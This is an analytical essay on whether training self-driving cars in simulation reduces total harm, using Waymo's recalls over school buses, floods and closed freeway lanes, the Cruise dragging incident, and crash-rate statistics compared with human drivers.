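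Waymo says the model lets it "explore situations that were never directly observed by our fleet" and that the scenes stay realistic far from the recorded drive, where a reconstruction would fail. The announcement shows many examples but gives no measurements of how accurate the scenes are or how much training in them improves a policy. The Chinese company Baidu introduced its own system, Apollo World, in November 2026.

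A generator like this makes scenes much easier to produce, but someone still has to request them. Waymo's examples include a lion, a pedestrian in a T-rex costume and a tumbleweed the size of a car. Neither a school bus nor a lane closed off with cones appears in any of the captions, though companies naturally pick striking examples for announcements, and Waymo may also test much more ordinary scenes.

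The rarest scenes are also the hardest to check, because a credibility assessment needs real runs to compare with the simulated ones. Waymo presumably has no lidar recordings of its cars driving towards a tornado. It can check the model on rain and snow, but then has to assume that the model is about as accurate for weather its cars have never driven in.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Starting in September 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop for such a bus, then drove on while children were still getting on or off.

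Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted the behavior of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the road.

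The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers investigating a rise in such cases found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The correction stops cars from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

Simulated driving could in principle have exposed the problem before release. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, it said the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet covered roughly 17 million miles between mid-September, when the faulty release came into wide use, and the last citation, or about 1.4 million miles per citation. Ten million miles of simulated driving that matched the real world in every relevant way should have contained about seven such cases, with about a one-in-a-thousand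 chance of containing none.

Waymo hasn't published how far each release drives in simulation before it reaches the public. The simulated streets may have had too few school buses, or the buses may have behaved in ways that never triggered the wrong prediction. The cars may also have passed simulated buses without any automatic check counting this as an infraction.

The violations continued after the correction. Austin's school district recorded 19 illegal passings, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026, about a month after the recall.

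In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the correction had been adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the review covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited.

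The correction may have done what it was designed to do, despite the later violations. A car might pass a school bus because it misjudges which vehicle is blocking the other, or because it doesn't detect the stop arm behind another vehicle, and correcting the first mistake wouldn't correct the second. NHTSA's review is meant to establish what caused the violations and whether the remedy was adequate.

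### A flood the car could see

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down but kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not always stopping for such water on faster roads, but doesn't explain why the cars behaved this way.

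One of the example scenes Waymo had published about two months earlier showed a suburban cul-de-sac under stagnant flood water, with furniture floating in it. The company could therefore already generate a flood, but that doesn't show that it had trained or tested its cars on one, and a cul-de-sac is quite different from a road with a 40 mph limit. The car had detected the water, so the mistake seems to have been mainly in deciding how to respond.

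To teach that decision, a simulator has to get the consequences right as well as the images. A two-tonne car with a 9-square-metre underside, treated as a watertight box, floats when the water rises about 22 cm above its underside, because it then displaces two tonnes of water. With 15 cm of ground clearance, that happens in water about 37 cm deep. Real cars leak, and a current can push one off the road before it floats. From a distance, 10 cm of muddy water can look much like 40 cm, so a video generator might show the car driving through either. An agent that never lost control in simulated water would learn that slowing down is enough.

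A developer could fix this by giving each simulated flood a depth and calculating when the car floats. The agent still couldn't tell the depth from its sensors, but it could learn that stopping is better on average than guessing. Because this danger is easy to describe, a rule to stop for any water of unknown depth might work just as well, though it would also strand cars at puddles.

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from such roads when the risk of flooding was high. It applied these limits on the day of the incident. In a letter of 11 May, NHTSA noted that the company had yet to supply a final remedy. Such restrictions should prevent most repeats, but a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day.

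### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with roadworks is the best documented of these cases because it recurred after a remedy. The spring and June entries in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) gives the date of the return to Bay Area freeways, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the autumn incident counts.

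| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software in its driverless cars |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
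| Around the end of July | Cars are due back on Bay Area freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the work zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The new software was meant to recognise work zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

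A simulator can easily miss this fault if it treats cones only as objects to avoid. US federal guidance allows cones along a closed lane to be up to two feet apart for every mph of the speed limit, or 130 feet (about 40 metres) at 65 mph. A car can pass through such a gap without touching anything, and a simulator that detects collisions by checking for overlapping boxes would record a clean drive. For the simulator to catch the fault, someone has to mark the space behind the cones as closed. Waymo's rules for this aren't public, so it is unclear whether its simulator had this weakness.

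The 13 spring incidents happened on only three dates. Cars that run the same software and meet the same closure are likely to make the same mistake, so a fleet can repeat an error many times before anyone intervenes. This should also make testing easier, because one accurate simulation of the Bay Area closure might have shown what all seven cars would do.

In November, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. It attributed the problem to unusual circumstances and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department still found an "imminent hazard to public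 safety" despite Waymo's earlier corrective measures. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too.

The June remedy did not solve the problem, though it may have made it less common. Waymo listed 13 incidents over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn. The fleet grew between the two periods, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the incident rate fell without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each. Some of the autumn incidents may also have had new causes.

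Waymo filed another recall on the same day, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. A person would assume that the officer's order still applied while a truck passed between them. An agent can learn this only if simulated officers sometimes disappear from view while their orders still apply. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, too recently to tell whether the update works.

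### After the first collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman beneath it, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

Cruise told NHTSA that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, after which it was designed to move the car out of traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the woman's legs were in view of one of the car's side cameras the whole time, but the software didn't classify or track them. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after similar collisions. It estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury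 might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Pulling over appears to have been a programmed response, so the crash doesn't show what an agent trained by reinforcement learning would have done. But many simulators couldn't have taught an agent a better response. If training episodes end at the first collision, the agent learns to avoid collisions but is never rewarded or penalised for what it does after one. Its behaviour after a real crash then depends on how the network happens to generalise from ordinary driving, where pulling over is often sensible.

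Letting the simulation continue after a collision isn't enough to teach an agent the right response. CARLA deletes a pedestrian who has been hit, so an agent that drove on would find an empty road. If a simulator kept the pedestrian in place but penalised each collision only once, dragging them would bring no further penalty. The simulator would have to keep the injured person in the scene, penalise any movement that could hurt them further, and hide them from the agent's sensors about as often as a real car would lose sight of them.

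The right choice depends on how likely it is that someone is under the car. Let p be that probability, D the harm of moving with a person beneath, and B the harm of staying in the lane, where another vehicle might hit the stationary car. The car should stay put whenever

pD > B.

If D is a thousand times as large as B, the car should stay put whenever p is above 0.1%. After hitting something it can't identify, a car will seldom have grounds to be 99.9% sure that nobody is there. Designers could therefore write a rule that keeps the car still until a person has checked, with exceptions for places such as a railway crossing. They would still need to simulate the aftermath of crashes to find out whether the car recognises that it has hit someone.

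### Missing from the simulator, or different in it?

None of these recalls proves that Waymo had failed to simulate the situation. Its engineers had almost certainly thought of school buses, floods and roadworks, since all are familiar. The public filings describe what the cars did and sometimes why, but not which tests the software had passed. The tests may have left out school buses, or the cars may have handled simulated buses well but failed with real ones because the simulation differed in an important way.

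The company could investigate by running the old software in a simulated copy of the scene. If the simulated car also drives between the cones, the simulator could have exposed the fault, so either the tests left out scenes like this one or nobody acted on the result. If the simulated car stops, the simulator must differ from the road in some way that affects the decision, such as how clearly the cones show up at night. Engineers should build the copy from the recording before they see what the software does in it. If they keep adjusting the scene until the car fails, they show only that the simulator can represent the fault, not that ordinary testing would have found it.

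Waymo may well have done this, and NHTSA could ask for the results. Recall filings would be much more informative about simulation if developers stated in them whether they had tested the situation before release and whether the old software failed again in a reconstruction.

Waymo's published information suggests that different failures need different kinds of tests. The school-bus fault appeared after a change to the prediction software, which suggests that Waymo either didn't repeat the relevant tests or repeated them with buses that didn't trigger the fault. In the flood, the car detected the water but responded badly, and a simple simulator without images can test that decision. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise closure signs. An object-level simulator that gives the agent a list of closed roads would not reveal this failure, so finding it requires realistic images or real signs.

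The recalls also include only failures. When Waymo's cars handle a situation well because they practised it in simulation, there is no recall, and nobody outside the company can count those cases. The filings therefore show that coverage or transfer was incomplete, but not how many failures simulation prevented. Waymo also reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, which is compatible with repeated failures in particular situations.

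### Turning failures into tests

Developers reply that they can quickly turn a failure on the road into a simulated test for the whole fleet. Engineers reconstruct the scene, vary the speeds, positions and weather, and train or reprogram the policy until it handles the variations. They can then run the test on every later release. A person who learns not to drive into flood water teaches hardly anyone else, but a software fix can reach every car. Within eight weeks of the first known case, Waymo had updated more than 3,000 cars to correct how they respond to school buses.

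How well this works depends on whether failures keep recurring in the same form. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and has 20 failures a week. If there are ten kinds of failure, each occurring once per million miles, engineers will see most of them within a week or two and can fix them all. If there are instead 10,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles, the fleet still has 20 failures a week at first, but nearly every one is new. Even if engineers fix each kind perfectly the first time it appears, the failure rate falls by only about 10% in a year. Koopman has made a similar argument about what he describes as a heavy tail of rare events.

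If most failures are this rare and varied, waiting for them to happen won't work. That is the best reason to build generators such as the Waymo World Model, which might produce many kinds of failure before the fleet encounters them. It would help most if engineers used it to generate large numbers of ordinary scenes with small, unplanned differences, because a list of strange events includes only those its writers thought of.

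Even a common kind of failure can come back in another form, as it did in the freeway recalls. After the April incidents in Phoenix, Waymo made operational changes, including better awareness of closures. In May, cars in the Bay Area drove between cones, and in the autumn, after the software update, the fleet entered closed lanes again. A fix that handles a recorded scene and minor variations of it may not handle a closure in another city.

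Developers can measure this by holding some failures back for testing. For example, Waymo could have developed its remedy using only the Phoenix incidents, then tested it on reconstructions of the Bay Area ones. If the new software had failed there, the company would have known that its fix for the Phoenix closures didn't solve the general problem. The test would be crude, with only 13 incidents in three clusters, but it would be more informative than another successful run through scenes the engineers had already used.

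## Whether total risk falls or moves to after release

Waymo's policy did its trial and error in simulation, and its trouble with school buses, floods and closed lanes came after release. To find out whether simulation reduces risk or only postpones it, we have to add up the harm from every stage:

total harm = harm in training + harm in supervised road tests + D × h,

where D is the distance the fleet drives after release and h is the average harm per kilometre.

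Simulation removes most of the harm in training, but a little remains because someone has to drive around collecting data for the simulator. Simulation may also replace some supervised testing. It could lower or raise h, since the policy may learn to handle rare dangers or pick up habits that work only in the simulator.

In their 2025 work on self-play, Cornelisse and colleagues found that 0.44% of trained agents still collided in a typical nine-second scene not used in training, or about one collision for every half-hour of driving. They built these agents to simulate traffic, but if a developer put such a policy in a real car, its crashes would happen on real roads.

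Suppose a developer can train a policy either on the road under supervision or in a simulator, and the fleet then drives a billion kilometres. The table shows the number of injury crashes. The numbers are invented, although 0.4 per million km is close to Waymo's actual rate.

| How the policy trained | Training | Supervised tests | Service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the road | 12 | 5 | 1,000 × 0.40 = 400 | 417 |
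| In a simulator, safer in service | 2 | 5 | 1,000 × 0.36 = 360 | 367 |
| In a simulator, less safe in service | 2 | 5 | 1,000 × 0.42 = 420 | 427 |

If the simulator-trained car is 10% safer in service, it avoids 50 injury crashes, 10 in training and 40 after release. If it is 5% less safe, it causes 20 more crashes after release, which outweighs the 10 avoided in training. The two effects cancel out if crashes after release rise by 2.5%, or 10 crashes. That rise would be too small to detect in the crash records, because a count of 400 varies by about 20 in either direction by chance.

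The result depends heavily on D. A fleet that drove only 10 million km would have about four injury crashes in service, so h would have to rise by 250% to cancel the saving. But Waymo reported in March 2026 that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, and at that pace a billion kilometres takes three years. If the developer had to repeat the road training for each major release, simulation would prevent more harm, but still little compared with the harm in service.

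Simulation could have a much larger effect by bringing a safe car into service sooner. At the human crash rate that Waymo uses for comparison, people driving a billion kilometres in the same areas would have about 2,300 injury crashes. A year of driving by Waymo's current fleet in place of people would avoid roughly 650 injury crashes. This argument works only if the car is that much safer on the day of its release, when there is very little evidence from the road.

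### The rule of three

Suppose crashes of a certain kind happen independently, at a constant rate of r per kilometre. The chance of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives

r = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

If a car drives n kilometres without an event, the 95% upper bound on its event rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of driving that far without an event would be less than 5%. To show that it is no worse than human drivers, a car therefore has to drive about three times the average human distance between events without having one.

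The table applies the rule to four kinds of event. The first two human rates come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. The serious-injury rate is Waymo's human benchmark for the cities where it operates. The death rate is the US average of 1.26 per 100 million miles, given in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. The last column assumes a fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day.

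| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 4.06 | 740,000 | 2.5 months |
| Crash with an injury | 1.49 | 2 million | 7 months |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 4 years |
| Death | 0.0126 | 238 million | 65 years |

The US death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). The figure in the last row could therefore be from 214 to 273 million miles, depending on which year's rate is used.

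Waymo launched its services with far fewer driverless miles than this. Its cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020, the year it opened its service to the public there. They drove 70,000 in San Francisco in 2022 and 140,000 in Los Angeles in 2023, also the years service began. Even 74,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above one per 25,000 miles, about ten times the human rate. Waymo (2023) reported two police-reportable collisions in its first million driverless miles. For two events, the upper bound on the rate is 6.3/n instead of 3/n, so the true rate could still have been one and a half times the human rate.

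A difference in fatal crash rates takes much longer to detect. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Over the same period and in the same urban areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 1.1 per 50 million miles. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of having no fatal crashes over the distance Waymo drove.

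Developers have other evidence before a launch, from simulation and supervised driving. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but all of the crashes began with human mistakes, so the test can't measure how often the software will make mistakes of its own, such as driving between the cones of a closed lane.

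### Kalra and Paddock's estimate, ten years later

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated that driverless cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to prove that they were safe, depending on what a developer wants to show. That would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not simply "drive their way to safety". *AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security writer Schneier, reprints their abstract.

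Driverless fleets have since reached the lower end of that range. Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, and they now add about 200 million a year. At that rate, reaching the upper end of 200 billion miles would take about a thousand years.

But Kalra and Paddock were writing about proof before release, and they were right about that. Waymo drove nearly all of its miles after it opened its service, so the public was already sharing the road with the cars while the evidence accumulated. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, written when Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, estimated that Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a single death to show parity with human drivers on deaths. The fleet grew much faster than the estimate assumed, but it also had a fatal crash.

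### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo compares its 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with human driving in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

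The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent than the benchmark, and crashes that injured cyclists were 86% less frequent. The reduction was largest at intersections, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. It was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. In earlier data from Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other drivers ran into them only 40% less often, which may explain the smaller reduction.

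The benchmark includes all human drivers of passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury crash rate upward, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The choice of area matters even more. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27 for the San Francisco urban area. Adding unreported crashes would raise their figure to only about 1.9. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards dense streets, which seems fair because its cars drive there. Even against 1.9, Waymo's rate of 0.67 in San Francisco is 64% lower, which is still a large benefit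 but well short of the 90% that Waymo reports for the city.

Waymo's method comes from two peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers, Kusano and colleagues. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises them, the 2024 paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The 2025 paper extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types.

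Insurance claims don't depend on what people tell the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than among human drivers overall. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent models. So Waymo's advantage doesn't come mainly from having newer cars.

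Teoh and colleagues provide the most independent check, although they too rely on Waymo for the mileage. They read the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with a known injury were 81% less frequent. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but that figure is based on two crashes.

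### What the critics say

Zipper (2026) collects the main objections in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan says that comparing Waymo's cars with ordinary human driving isn't fair because the cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving freeways out of the benchmark solves only part of this problem. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so the two groups were probably still driving on different kinds of street.

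Koopman points out that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for about half of their mileage in California, so there are fewer people to get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. This may help to explain the low injury rate, but it can't explain why airbag deployments are also down 82%, because airbags deploy in empty cars too.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University objects that nobody outside Waymo knows how much its remote staff contribute. Because the staff help, the crash rate describes them and the car together. That doesn't make the rate wrong, but it could change without any change to the software if Waymo expanded and had fewer remote staff per car.

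The human benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car can beat that average and still be worse than an attentive driver. A good average can also hide conditions in which automated cars do worse than people. Gizmodo describes a matched study in which automated cars had fewer accidents overall but 5.25 times the human rate at dawn and dusk, and nearly twice the human rate when turning. The turning result probably no longer applies to Waymo's cars, given their record at intersections.

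A reply in The Argument says the injury and airbag data are more than sufficient. Its author discloses that their spouse works at Google, Waymo's sister company. I think the reply is right about injuries on city streets, where a large reduction remains after every correction above. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes reported between August 2025 and March 2026 and judged that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them.

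By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, and a different car then struck and killed the rider. Zipper quotes a calculation that makes Waymo look worse than the average American driver, with one death per 64 million miles compared with one per 80 million.

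The calculation mixes two measures. It counts a whole death against Waymo for each fatal crash its cars were involved in, but divides human deaths among all the vehicles on the road. Koopman instead divides each death by the number of vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths, compared with the 1.6 expected at the US average. Alternatively, we can count involvements in fatal crashes for both. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have 2.8 involvements over 127 million miles, compared with Waymo's two.

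Both comparisons rest on too few deaths to be conclusive, and there has been at least one more death since. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. At the current pace, that is more than eight years away, but it would come sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

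### Tesla and the other services

No other American robotaxi company publishes enough mileage data to calculate a comparable rate. An IIHS spokesperson told Zipper that the data on Tesla and Amazon-owned Zoox were insufficient to draw any conclusions. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* attempts an estimate but warns that the estimate requires a "dizzying number of assumptions".

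Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that a person would probably have reported, 38 of them in 2023, the year Cruise stopped driverless operation. Without the cars' mileage, we can't tell whether that is a high or low rate. The study's results for Waymo don't apply to other companies, whose cars have different sensors, software and safety procedures.

### Why this record can't isolate the effect of simulation

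Waymo's low injury rate is good evidence about Waymo's cars, but not about simulated training in particular. The cars also rely on lidar, detailed maps, years of supervised testing, remote staff and data from the fleet's mistakes. They follow speed limits and avoid some roads and weather. Any of these could account for much of the reduction in injuries, and there is no otherwise identical fleet trained without simulation to compare them with.

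A fair experiment would need two versions of the policy that differ only in how they were trained, driving the same cars on the same streets. If one version had half as many injury crashes as the other, the difference would probably show within 100 million miles of driving by each. A test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference would take about 2 billion miles each. Detecting the 2.5% rise that cancels the saving in the invented example would take nearly 40 billion miles each. Comparisons in simulation or on a test track would be much cheaper, but the answer would again depend on how well those tests predict safety on the road.

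The record also pools many software releases. Liu doubts that it makes sense to combine version 1.0 with version 3.0, and Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after each major update. Waymo correctly replies that dividing the miles into smaller groups weakens the statistics, and that recent miles dominate the total anyway. But a policy trained in a new simulator is still judged by its predecessor's record until it has driven enough miles to be judged on its own.

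### Safer per mile, but more miles

Harm per mile can fall while total harm rises, if people travel more. At Waymo's reported rates, 5.6 robotaxi miles cause as many injury crashes as one human-driven mile. If a robotaxi drives one empty mile for each one-mile car trip it replaces, injury crashes still fall by 64%, compared with 82% if it drives no empty miles.

A robotaxi trip that replaces a train ride adds risk because it doesn't replace any driving. Waymo argues that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased. That threshold doesn't follow from its crash rates, because whether crashes increase depends on which trips the robotaxis replace. Koopman prefers to count deaths per person instead of per mile, which would include the effect of extra travel.

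### People who never agreed to a trial

Training in a simulator doesn't require anyone's consent. On the road, passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi and safety drivers accept the job, but a pedestrian crossing in front of the car hasn't agreed to the risk. Even if total harm falls, some of the people harmed will be people who would otherwise have been safe.

Schneier describes two opposing comparisons with medicine. A co-writer of a book on automated driving says that regulators would halt a drug trial after so many deaths, and that a drug company can't excuse them by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. A neurosurgeon who wants driverless cars to spread quickly answers that doctors also stop trials when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical.

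The people who monitor a drug trial compare death rates with and without the drug rather than stopping the trial at the first death, because some patients would have died anyway. But patients in a trial have agreed to take part, and someone independent of the company watches the results. Other road users have neither protection when a company tests a car among them and decides for itself which data to publish.

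It would be impossible to ask every pedestrian to consent to the risk from driverless cars. The state already accepts the risk from learner drivers on pedestrians' behalf, because everyone has to learn somehow. Public authorities can do the same for driverless cars, but only if they know what the risk is. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says the federal monitoring system needs improvement, and Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and location, which would be a modest requirement for using public streets.

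The public may also care about more than total risk. Koopman expects people to judge robotaxis incident by incident, particularly when a car endangers schoolchildren in a way that a human driver wouldn't. A developer could prevent a hundred ordinary crashes and still lose permission to operate after one such incident.

### What each stage of release can detect

Developers limit the danger by releasing cars in stages. The cars first drive with a safety driver, then without one in a small area, and finally in more places and larger numbers.

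Testing with a safety driver lets a developer find frequent mistakes. If a policy makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, 100 cars driving 100 miles a day will produce about one a day. But this stage can't directly measure how often the car would crash without the driver, because the driver prevents many of the crashes. The developer has to estimate what would have happened, usually in simulation, so an error in the simulator can affect this stage too. The driver also may not be watching, as the crash in Tempe showed.

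Driverless operation in a limited area gives the first real crash rate. Our fleet of 100 cars would need seven months without an injury crash to show that its injury crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Serious injuries and deaths are too rare for a fleet this size to measure their rates. But a small fleet limits the damage while the developer is still learning. If a new release has a fault that causes one serious crash every million miles, 100 cars will have one about every 14 weeks, while a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week will have about four in the first week.

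Expansion reveals rarer faults but also changes the driving conditions, so a good record in one city is only partial evidence of safety in the next. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Waymo (2026) first included Atlanta in its analysis in June, and by the end of that month the company had driven only 8.6 million miles there. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the safety of driving in snow will need separate evidence.

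Releasing in stages matters for software updates as well as for new cities. At its present size and crash rate, Waymo's fleet has nearly three injury crashes a week. If an update installed in every car doubled that rate, the increase would probably be visible within a month, after about ten extra injury crashes. If the update were first installed in a tenth of the cars, the doubling would take most of a year to detect, after about the same number of extra crashes. The slower rollout helps most with severe faults that engineers can recognise from a single incident, because fewer cars can repeat the mistake before someone stops them.
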